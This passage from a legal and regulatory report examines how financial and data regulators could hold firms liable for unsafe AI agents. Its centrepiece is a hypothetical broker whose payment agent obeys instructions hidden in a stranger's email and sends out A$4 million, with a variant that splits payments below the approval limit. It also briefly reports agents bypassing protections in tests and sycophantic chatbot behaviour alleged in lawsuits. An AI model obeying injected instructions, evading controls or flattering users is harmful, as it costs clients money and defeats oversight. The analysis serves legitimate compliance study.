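The FCA then published two documents that apply the existing rules in more detail. The first, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October and collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. In a summary carried by LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm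 Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026), the FCA also warned against relying too much on AI providers. Equifax Ltd and TSB had both relied too much on suppliers inside their own corporate groups.

The second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and deals with agents directly. Albu (2026) gives the fullest account of it in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the agent or bought it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent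 has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

"In real time" is the most demanding part of this. A weekly review of an agent's payments might satisfy a general expectation of monitoring, but it could not stop a bad payment. Knight Capital's main monitoring tool had the same limitation.

Firms also have to prepare for their customers' AI agents, so a bank could fall short of its duties even if it deploys no agents itself. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, how to tell what the customer has authorised it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all.

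In separate advice to consumers, the FCA describes ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting it act within limits set in advance (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). At the end of November, the FCA repeated that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

### The Information Commissioner's warning

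Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed AI agents on 8 October. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes this as a strong warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their technology acts autonomously. Air Canada had earlier lost after making roughly the opposite argument about its chatbot.

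British data protection law still requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", the broad standard that the retailer DSG breached. This standard applies to any organisation that handles personal data, so the ICO can act against a shop or a hospital that no financial regulator supervises.

The ICO was also asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about reports of agents bypassing protections during tests. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that these are enquiries and the ICO has found nobody in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that the way developers train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

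The ICO invited evidence on agents until 20 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the six themes include security, keeping logs, and who counts as the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The evidence will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will have more force than ordinary guidance. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, departing from such a code does not by itself make an organisation liable, but a court must take relevant parts into account.

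### Technical advice on agents

Financial regulators mostly describe the results they want, so a court looking for technical detail could turn to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released this guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers attacks on agents, weaknesses in them and risks from their own behaviour.

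According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, recommend that firms build in security from the start and expand their use of agents gradually from lower-risk tasks. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter summary, in which organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

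The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian agency behind the guidance, also publishes the Essential Eight, a set of protections that ASIC relied on when it criticised Fortnum's cybersecurity policy. In its letter of 8 May, ASIC again referred licensees to the Directorate's advice. ASIC could use the new guidance on agents in the same way.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem that APRA found in access controls. The identity consultancy IDMWORKS lists the paper's questions: how an agent should prove its identity, how to decide what it may do as its behaviour changes, how to record actions so that a firm can attribute them to the agent, and how to prevent prompt injection,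 an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. NIST took comments until 2 April, and is separately adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. Because NIST was still seeking answers to these questions, the draft is poor evidence that careful firms already had them.

Evidence of what firms do would be more persuasive, as the tugs with working radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*. According to a draft report on AI in finance described by Freshfields, some institutions give each agent its own identifier, require human approval before it deals with outside systems, and restrict its transactions, particularly with customers' money. The draft also covers "kill switches" for stopping a system at once. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* adds the test of whether a firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services.

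### Five controls and who asks for them

| Control | Financial regulators | Technical bodies, firms and their lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | APRA: a list of AI tools and uses | Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel: compare each use with the FCA's examples |
| Limited access | APRA: strong management of powerful accounts, and controls over agents | Joint guidance of 1 May: no broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. NIST: draft work on agents' identities and permissions |
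| Human approval | APRA: human involvement in high-risk decisions. FCA: advice to consumers on approving transactions or setting limits, according to Business Quarter | Some institutions: approval before an agent deals with outside systems, according to Freshfields |
| Monitoring | APRA: continuous, and closer for critical uses. FCA: controls that work in real time, according to Albu | NIST: draft work on records that attribute each action to an agent |
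| Fallback | APRA: a credible fallback for critical operations and a feasible exit from suppliers. FCA: resilience of the firm's and its partners' systems, according to Albu | CMS: ability to suspend an agent without disrupting services |

APRA asks for all five controls in the table, and no other body on the list contradicts it. But the table's entries are much less exact than the measures in FIIG's case, where ASIC and FIIG agreed on quarterly access reviews and 14-character passwords. Nobody has specified the maximum payment an agent may make alone or how quickly a firm must be able to stop an agent. A regulator could already use the table to prove its case against a firm that kept no inventory and let its agent open every client file. If the firm had each control in some form, the regulator would need an expert to explain why those controls were inadequate.

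The sources also differ on which tasks are suitable for agents. The FCA expects agents to make payments and is concerned with how firms control them. If the security agencies' advice about low-risk tasks set the legal standard, a bank could hardly let an agent move customers' money. A bank that did what the FCA describes would have a good answer to an expert who cited only the security agencies.

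### What guidance can prove

Courts can treat guidance as evidence that a firm was warned, as the Third Circuit did with the FTC's guidebook in Wyndham's case. In Britain, the FCA can use a warning to help show that a risk was foreseeable, as the FSA did with its 2004 report in its case against Nationwide. APRA's letter lists prompt injection and the manipulation of AI agents as common methods of attack. A bank that received the letter could not credibly call such an attack unforeseeable.

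Guidance can also help to establish the standard of care. Under Justice Rofe's test in the RI Advice case, experts inform that standard, and they may rely partly on published advice. The joint guidance has an advantage here over a regulator's own publications because most of the agencies that wrote it would have no part in the case, whereas APRA and the FCA would be relying on expectations they had written themselves. Lawyers already expect such disputes. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to build "defensible records" of how they reduced the risks of agents.

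Guidance can also protect firms. In its *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual*, the FCA commits not to act against a firm for behaviour that it considers in line with guidance current at the time. Firms therefore have reason to keep dated copies of guidance, especially of web pages that may change. The FCA updated its collection of examples on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it. Likewise, a regulator should not use advice from late 2026 to condemn an agent that a firm deployed in 2025, unless the firm kept using it unchanged after the advice came out.

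A regulator also has to do more than show that a firm ignored its advice. In a contested case, the judge could find that a particular business did not need a recommended control, and might well hesitate to treat every item on APRA's list as compulsory for a business with ten employees.

### Critics of the approach

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to LawFuel, it recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how the existing rules apply, including senior managers' responsibility for harm that AI causes. The committee did not ask for an AI statute.

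The FCA's October paper met the deadline, but it probably did not show firms the minimum the law requires. Its examples of good practice show what the FCA admires, and a firm can fall short of them without breaking the law. Its examples of poor practice are a better guide to what the FCA might punish, but they do not mark the minimum either. Firms had the same trouble working out the minimum from the FTC's complaints.

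The financial industry does not agree on how much more detail it wants. TheCityUK, an industry body, asks in its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* for targeted clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers apply, particularly where firms depend on technology providers that no financial regulator supervises. Some of its members would welcome non-binding illustrative scenarios, while others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem. Their caution is understandable, because supervisors can easily come to treat an illustration as an expectation.

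Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material on AI in British financial services over 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. A bank whose agent mishandles a customer's data could face questions from the FCA, the PRA and the ICO, each under a different general duty.

The most practical objection concerns human approval. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators’ Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) reports that participants in discussions of the regulators' approach questioned how a "human-in-the-loop" can have a meaningful role as AI systems make more of the decisions. If an agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, a person who must approve each one will either make it too slow to be useful or click through the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings. APRA avoids part of the difficulty by asking for human involvement only in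 high-risk decisions, but the firm then has to identify those decisions in advance. It may consider an agent that reads emails and updates address records harmless, even though a fraudster could use it to change where a bank sends a customer's security codes.

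## How would a regulator build a case over an unsafe AI agent?

No regulator in the cases so far dealt with an AI agent in the full sense, so the case that follows is hypothetical, but it relies on real duties and precedents.

### The invented broker

A licensed Australian broker holds money for private investors, and four clerks make its payments by hand. On 3 August 2026 the broker gives an AI agent access to its email inbox and payment system, so that the agent can read clients' requests and pay out their money. The broker's written policy requires an employee to approve any payment above A$10,000. It keeps one clerk to approve these payments and moves the other three to different work, which saves A$300,000 a year.

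The remaining clerk cannot keep up. On 1 September a manager switches off the approval check so that clients get their money on time, and nobody switches it back on. On 20 October a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends A$4 million of clients' money to the stranger's account. This is prompt injection, which APRA had listed as a common method of attack six months earlier.

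Australia also has specific rules about when a broker may withdraw clients' money, and this payment would very probably break them. This section leaves those rules out to show how far the general duties reach without them.

### An adviser in the agent's place

In the closest real case, a person did roughly what the agent does in the invented one. Macquarie Bank let customers authorise financial advisers to withdraw adviser fees, and nothing else, from their accounts. Advisers made the withdrawals through a bulk payment system, and ASIC (2022) alleged that nobody checked whether the payments were for fees. One adviser, Ross Hopkins, took almost A$3 million from 13 clients in 167 fraudulent transactions. Macquarie's system raised alerts on 97 of them for exceeding a set amount, but the bank had no procedure for reviewing alerts. The bank first defended the case, then admitted breaching section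 912A(1)(a). In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Macquarie Bank Limited* (2024), Justice Wigney approved a penalty of A$10 million.

The judge's reasoning applies well to an AI agent. Macquarie had given third parties a tool that could do more than its customers had authorised, and it knew that the third parties might misuse it, so it needed effective controls to prevent or detect unauthorised payments. The judge did not accept the high volume of transactions as an excuse. The hypothetical broker's agent could likewise exceed its authority, because it was technically able to pay anyone but was authorised only to pay clients what they asked for.

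Macquarie's staff had known for years that advisers, including Hopkins, were misusing the system. The hypothetical broker has had no earlier incident, so ASIC would need other evidence that the broker knew of the risk.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v HSBC Bank Australia Limited* (2026) concerns a bank's ability to stop suspicious payments before they leave. Customers could send money to other HSBC accounts within seconds. The bank admitted that for up to a year it could not intercept suspicious payments on this channel in real time, although it had better controls on some others. It also failed to use data on whether a customer's device, typing and mouse movements matched past behaviour. The penalty for these failures was A$10 million, part of a total of A$35 million.

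Checks on typing would do little about the hypothetical broker's AI agent, because it pays from the broker's own system with valid login details. Holding a payment until someone has reviewed it would work against a deceived agent as well as a thief.

### Competence

Paragraph (a) requires "all things necessary" for a competent service, so ASIC could not simply allege that the agent was unsafe. Justice Hespe held in the AustralianSuper case, in a passage that Justice Bennett adopted against HSBC, that a court has to identify the "things" the licensee needed to do and left undone. Against the invented broker, ASIC might list these:

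- keep the approval check running, or stop the agent from making large payments while it was off
- enforce the limit inside the payment system, where the agent could not get around it
- confirm by telephone before paying any account for the first time
- alert a senior manager whenever anyone switched off a payment control

The manager's good intentions would not help the broker, because a breach of paragraph (a) does not depend on intent. The broker's thorough testing of the agent in July would not be enough either. Under the principles Justice Bennett collected, a licensee has to look ahead to what could go wrong and cannot hold "doggedly" to a procedure after experience reveals its flaws. The growing queue of unapproved payments in August revealed flaws in the broker's procedure.

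The broker's best reply is that the duty does not require perfection and applies mainly to systems. The broker could point out that one manager made one bad decision, which lasted seven weeks, while the failures at FIIG lasted more than four years. ASIC would answer that the system was defective because one person could disable the main safeguard without anyone else noticing. I think this is ASIC's strongest argument.

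Paragraph (e) separately requires a licensee to maintain its competence to provide its services, and a breach carries the same penalty. ASIC has not relied on it in any of its three cybersecurity cases. ASIC could do so here if nobody at the broker understood what the agent could do, but the allegation would largely repeat the one under paragraph (a).

### Resources

FIIG had IT staff but still breached paragraph (d), which requires adequate resources. The Federal Court of Australia recorded that FIIG needed people with enough responsibility for the work and enough time to do it properly.

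ASIC would argue that one clerk was not enough. Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts this argument in general terms, noting that when AI replaces or supplements human oversight, questions may arise about whether a licensee still has adequate technological and human resources. The broker would reply that automation is supposed to need fewer people, and that no rule sets the number of clerks. Both points are sound, and they would probably defeat an allegation based only on the three transfers. But the manager switched off the check because one clerk could not do the work, which is good evidence of inadequate staffing.

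### Risk systems and the broker's own policy

The hypothetical broker met the first requirement of paragraph (h), to identify its risks, reasonably well, and its policy shows that it recognized the danger of large mistaken payments. But it then stopped applying the control and had no way to notice that it had stopped.

The simplest part of ASIC's case is that the broker breached its own policy, the same ground on which ASIC obtained its declaration against FIIG under paragraph (h). To prove the breach, ASIC would need little more than the policy and a record of the system's settings.

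The broker would object that its policy was stricter than the law. Other careful brokers might set the limit at A$50,000, and a court should not punish a firm for setting itself a stricter one. That would be a good defence if the agent had sent the stranger A$15,000, but it sent A$4 million, 400 times the limit. No expert is likely to recommend letting an agent send that much to a new account unsupervised.

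The case could have been harder if the hidden instructions had told the agent to make 404 payments of A$9,900, a total of A$3,999,600. Every payment would have been below the limit, so the approval check would not have stopped any of them even if it had been on. ASIC would then have had to prove that the policy itself was inadequate, perhaps because it set no limit on the total the agent could pay in a day.

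### What the experts would say

Under Justice Rofe's test, the court would ask what a reasonable person qualified in the field would have done. ASIC would do well to call an expert who secures payment systems as well as a specialist in AI models. The security expert would testify that an agent which reads strangers' emails will sometimes treat their contents as instructions. A careful practitioner therefore assumes that someone will eventually fool the agent, and limits how much damage it can do. The expert could cite APRA's letter, the security agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 and the financial institutions that already restrict their agents' transactions.

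The broker's expert would say that firms have not used such agents long enough to have settled practices. None of the guidance sets a maximum payment. The expert might add that human approval is a weak control, because a clerk facing hundreds of requests would probably have approved this one, much as Citigroup's trader overrode the warnings.

Both experts would probably agree that nobody can reliably stop an agent from being fooled. That would hurt the broker's case more than ASIC's, because it makes a check outside the agent more necessary. ASIC's barrister would then ask the broker's expert whether they would have run this agent with the check switched off. If the expert says no, disputes about the right limit or the need for a telephone call would affect how many items on its list ASIC can prove, but probably not whether it wins.

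Mallesons' analysis suggests another defence for the broker. The firm sees parallels between using AI and any other major outsourcing arrangement. A licensee remains responsible for outsourced work, but the broker could argue that it picked a reputable agent and tested it, which is most of what ASIC expects of a firm that outsources.

The agent differs from an outside payments company in who sets its limits. A payments company has its own staff, approval procedures and legal duties, so choosing a good one is a safeguard. The agent had only the limits the broker gave it, and the broker removed the main one. Macquarie's case is a better comparison because it concerned controls over what the advisers could do, not how carefully anyone had chosen them.

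### The maximum penalty

The value of a penalty unit rose from A$330 to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). All of the invented broker's conduct came after that date. If ASIC proves breaches of paragraphs (a), (d) and (h):

50,000 units × A$364 = A$18.2 million for each breach

3 breaches × A$18.2 million = A$54.6 million

A fourth breach, under paragraph (e), would bring the total to A$72.8 million. The alternative maximum of 10% of annual turnover would matter only if the broker's turnover exceeded A$182 million, and it is capped at 2.5 million units, or A$910 million. Three times the benefit would be only about A$192,000, because the broker saved about A$64,000 in clerks' wages over the 78 days between launching the agent and losing the money.

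The actual penalty would be far lower than A$54.6 million, since all three breaches stem largely from one missing check. FIIG paid about 6% of its maximum penalty and Macquarie about 2%. Applying FIIG's percentage here gives A$3.3 million, though only as a rough illustration. In a passage Justice Bennett quoted, Justice Beach called it "conceptually problematic" to calibrate a penalty from other cases, because nobody can work out how much each factor contributed to the earlier penalties.

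The court could also order the broker to repair its systems. FIIG had to hire an ASIC-approved expert to report on what was missing, then agree a timetable for the work and have its chief executive confirm in writing that it was done. An order about an agent could be much simpler, such as a ban on payments above A$10,000 without a recorded human approval. Anyone could tell whether the broker was obeying it, so it would avoid the vagueness that led the Eleventh Circuit to cancel the FTC's order against LabMD.

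### The same facts in Britain

The FCA would probably start with Principle 3, on organisation and risk management, and Principle 2, on skill, care and diligence. It could add Principle 10, which requires a firm to arrange adequate protection for clients' assets when it is responsible for them. It would use much the same evidence as ASIC.

The FCA has to show fault, so the broker would argue that it could not have foreseen an attack by hidden text. Britain's cybersecurity agency had joined in the May guidance on agents, which weakens that argument. More basically, the broker did not need to foresee this particular attack, because it had created the check to catch wrong payments whatever their cause. A typing error could have sent the same A$4 million to the wrong person.

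The manager who switched off the check might also face action, if they held a senior enough post. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca personally for failing to take reasonable steps at TSB. He had accepted a supplier's assurances too readily, and switching off a safeguard is easier to criticise than that.

### The same facts under the American test

The SEC would be more likely than the FTC to act against an American broker, but the FTC's unfairness test is still a useful comparison because it weighs costs. Clients lost A$4 million, a substantial injury, and could not reasonably have avoided it because they could not see the agent's settings. It is harder to judge whether the missing precaution was worth its cost.

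Suppose that proper human approval costs A$300,000 a year, which pays for the three clerks. It cuts the yearly chance of losing A$4 million by 90%, but the chance without it is uncertain.

| Yearly chance without approval | Yearly chance with approval | Average yearly saving | Is the A$300,000 justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% × A$4 million = A$360,000 | Yes, so omitting approval is unfair |
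| 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% × A$4 million = A$180,000 | No, so the FTC's claim fails |

The break-even point is a yearly chance of about 8.3%, or one such loss every 12 years:

A$300,000 ÷ (0.9 × A$4 million) ≈ 8.3%

Nobody could measure the probability well enough to say which side of that line the broker was on. If 20 similar brokers had each run such an agent for a year and one had lost money, the obvious estimate would be 5%, but with so few firms, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%. Each side could find an expert to defend a figure that helps its case.

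The FTC could avoid this problem by choosing a cheaper precaution. A thief's account is almost always one that the broker has never paid before, so the broker could require approval only for first-time payments. If these are a tenth of the large payments, checking them might cost A$30,000 a year. Even if the checks only cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, they would save A$160,000 on average. The broker would have no good reason to omit them, and the precise probability would hardly matter.

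The calculation should also use the loss a careful firm would have expected, which may differ from the loss that happened. If the agent could reach A$8 million of clients' money, requiring approval for every large payment would be worth A$360,000 a year even at the 5% figure. A regulator should therefore find out early how much money the agent could move.

Even if the FTC won, it would get less than ASIC, with no fine for a first breach and no refunds through an injunction.

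### Why an agent case may be easier than a hacking case

A hacked company can say that a criminal broke in despite its efforts, and Justice Derrington had some sympathy with this in FIIG's case. The invented broker's position is less sympathetic, because no one broke in. The broker chose the agent, connected it to clients' money and decided how much it could send without approval. The broker could have let the agent prepare payments but not make them.

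An agent can also do the same damage with no criminal involved, for example by misreading a client's account number. Australian courts already penalise harm from a firm's own faulty systems. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026), system failures and poor processes had caused the bank to fail to respond properly to 277 online requests for help from customers who could not repay their loans. Westpac admitted breaching lenders' general duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, but proposed a penalty of A$10 million, while ASIC asked for A$30 million. Justice McEvoy found the bank's conduct "grossly negligent", though not deliberate or reckless, and imposed A$26 million. The penalty also covered breaches of a specific deadline for replying to customers, so it does not show how much the court would have imposed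 for breaching the general duty alone.

Records should help too. FIIG and ASIC could agree only that better security would have given an "increased chance" of stopping the theft. HSBC could not find its investigation reports for 160 of the 1,022 unauthorised transactions customers had reported. A well-designed agent logs the emails it opens and the payments it makes. Together with the system's settings, the log would show that the agent read the stranger's email, created a new payee and sent the money without anyone's approval. ASIC could then say with some confidence that if the check had been on, it would at least have put the payment in front of a person.

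ASIC might not be able to tell from the log why the agent obeyed, and it would have less evidence if the broker kept poor records. But ASIC does not need to know why the agent obeyed if its case is about the missing check. A broker with no usable log would also struggle to show that it had monitored the agent at all.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Section 912A | British Principles | American unfairness test |
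|---|---|---|---|
| The broker had no written policy | Breach still likely, but harder to prove | Breach still likely, but harder to prove | No real change |
| The vendor's update disabled the check | Depends on how soon the broker should have noticed | Depends on how soon the broker should have noticed | Depends on what checking the update would have cost |
| The bank stopped the payment | Breach still likely, lower penalty | Breach still likely, lower fine | The FTC has to show that injury was likely |

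If the broker had no policy, ASIC could not simply compare the broker's conduct with its own rules. Its expert would have to establish that a careful broker would have set a limit, and roughly what that limit would have been. But the broker would also lack its best evidence that it had thought about the risk at all. It would have failed to set up controls, rather than failed to apply them, and a judge might see that as worse when setting the penalty.

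If an update from the agent's vendor, rather than the manager, had disabled the check on 1 September, the broker could not defend itself just by blaming the vendor. ASIC (2024) expects "proper and ongoing due diligence" on AI suppliers. According to the National Law Review, ASIC also regards it as best practice to hold third-party models to the same standards as a firm's own.

The length of time the fault went unnoticed would matter most. If the theft came the morning after the update, the broker could fairly say that no reasonable firm would have discovered the fault by then, although ASIC would ask why it let a vendor change a payment system without testing the change first. After seven weeks, the broker would have to explain why nobody had asked why the approval requests had stopped, since a clerk's long queue suddenly emptying should have been a warning. The broker might recover its losses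 from the vendor under their contract, but it would still have breached its own duties.

Suppose the broker's bank found the payment suspicious and blocked it. ASIC's case on breach would be the same because section 912A does not require a loss. The broker would still have to report a significant breach, even though no client had noticed anything.

Smaller losses would reduce the penalty, but perhaps not by much. Macquarie paid A$10 million even though its customers lost only about A$700,000 in the period for which the court could penalise the bank. Penalties are meant to deter other breaches, and a small sum would not have deterred so large a bank. ASIC might well decide that a licence condition was enough for a small broker that lost nothing and admitted the breach early.

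The FTC would have the most trouble with this version, as it did against D-Link. The blocked payment is better evidence than the FTC had in that case, because a thief found and used the weakness. The FTC could argue that another attempt would probably have succeeded, but it would again need to estimate a probability that nobody has measured.

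## Can general duties reach AI developers that hold no licence?

If a vendor's careless update had switched off the invented broker's payment check, ASIC could have sued the broker but not the vendor, because section 912A binds only AFS licensees. A company that sells an AI agent does not need a financial licence just because a broker uses the agent. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a licence from those that do not. Most companies that build AI models are outside it, so a financial regulator usually has to reach them through the firms it licenses.

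### Reaching a developer through its customers

A licensee has to manage its suppliers, so a regulator that wants a developer to behave differently can put pressure on the developer's customers. The FCA did something similar when it fined Equifax Ltd for failing to check the security of its American parent. How well this works depends on the customer's bargaining power. Equifax Ltd had a right to audit its parent, but a broker with ten employees that buys an agent on standard terms may have no such right, and could not judge how the developer trained the model anyway. It can still restrict what the agent does, ask for test results or choose another supplier.

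A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If many firms depend on the same model, one fault can affect them all at once. A&O Shearman reports that regulators may have limited knowledge of how far firms share providers, which makes it harder to find a problem before it causes harm.

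A company's activities determine whether it falls within the FCA's regulatory perimeter, so an AI developer can come within it. If a chatbot recommends a particular investment to a particular person, it is doing work for which a human adviser would normally need a licence. According to A&O Shearman, 16% of consumers in an FCA-commissioned study reported using AI to help with their personal finances, while 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. The Mills Review recommended that, within three to six months, the FCA examine general-purpose models outside the perimeter, but it did not propose extending the perimeter, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

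A wider perimeter around advice would not reach the vendor in the broker's case. The vendor advises nobody and holds no client money.

### Critical third parties

Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party. The Treasury can do so only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it.

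Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can make rules for it, demand information and take enforcement action. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, these rules set outcomes, requiring a supplier to identify and manage the risks to its systemic services and communicate openly with regulators and client firms. This general duty is much like the one in paragraph (h) of section 912A, but it binds companies that hold no financial licence.

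HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four critical third parties, designated from 13 July 2026, which are companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, but the Treasury designated the companies that run their cloud services, and the regulators oversee only the systemic services those companies provide to the financial sector.

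The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence, and that existing rules already required regulated firms to manage the risks of AI. It has since designated the cloud providers and could add an AI developer at any time, because the law sets no maximum number. However, HM Treasury (2024) expected to designate only a small share of the sector's suppliers.

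Designation would become more likely if many banks ran important operations on one developer's model. But an outage would meet the statutory test more easily than a bad decision would. If the model behind ten banks' payment agents went offline, customers across the country might be unable to pay their bills. The loss from one broker's agent obeying a stranger's email would be far too small to threaten the financial system. The broker would also remain responsible, because designation does not relieve firms of their duty to manage their suppliers.

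### Consumer law and OpenAI

Consumer protection law applies to companies whether or not they hold a licence. In 2026 American states and campaign groups used it against AI developers in three sets of lawsuits.

| Who sued, and when | Defendants | Main law | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman | Ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices | Penalties, damages and court orders |
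| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Each state's consumer protection law | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to new models |

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman alongside five OpenAI entities. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Florida argues that OpenAI's rapid release of ChatGPT put consumers at risk, and it seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. The FTC, by contrast, cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5.

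In a statement quoted by News From The States, OpenAI responded that minors need significant protection and that it had put "industry leading protections and policies" in place. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists that request as under deliberation.

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and each sued in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according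 to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", as Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This claim resembles the FTC's older cases against companies that broke their promises, and it may be the easiest to prove. A judge can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without first deciding how much testing a careful developer would do.

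OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The states' allegations may all concern events before then, as the Associated Press noted in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If so, the release would not excuse earlier breaches, but it could weaken the case for an order about the current product. The states reply that the current version may be no safer.

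These suits could end in settlement, as most of the cybersecurity cases did. Nearly every state had brought claims against Meta over social media and children, and in August 2026 Meta settled them for $18 billion. If OpenAI also settles, the states will get money and promises, but no judge will have decided what a developer's general duties require.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

Four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, are asking a San Francisco judge to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They allege five unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to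 Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The nonprofits cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share registration documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nationwide and Tesco Bank had ignored specific warnings, which made it easy to show that their risks were foreseeable. The AI companies issued the warnings themselves, so they can hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

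Foreseeability alone is not enough under California's law against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that a practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), which held that an organisation can count staff time diverted to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits will probably need to show a similar loss.

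They will also have to persuade the judge that a court should decide the matter. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would involve them in complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001). Whether to halt frontier AI is a much larger policy question than the one in that case, which concerned a health care contract.

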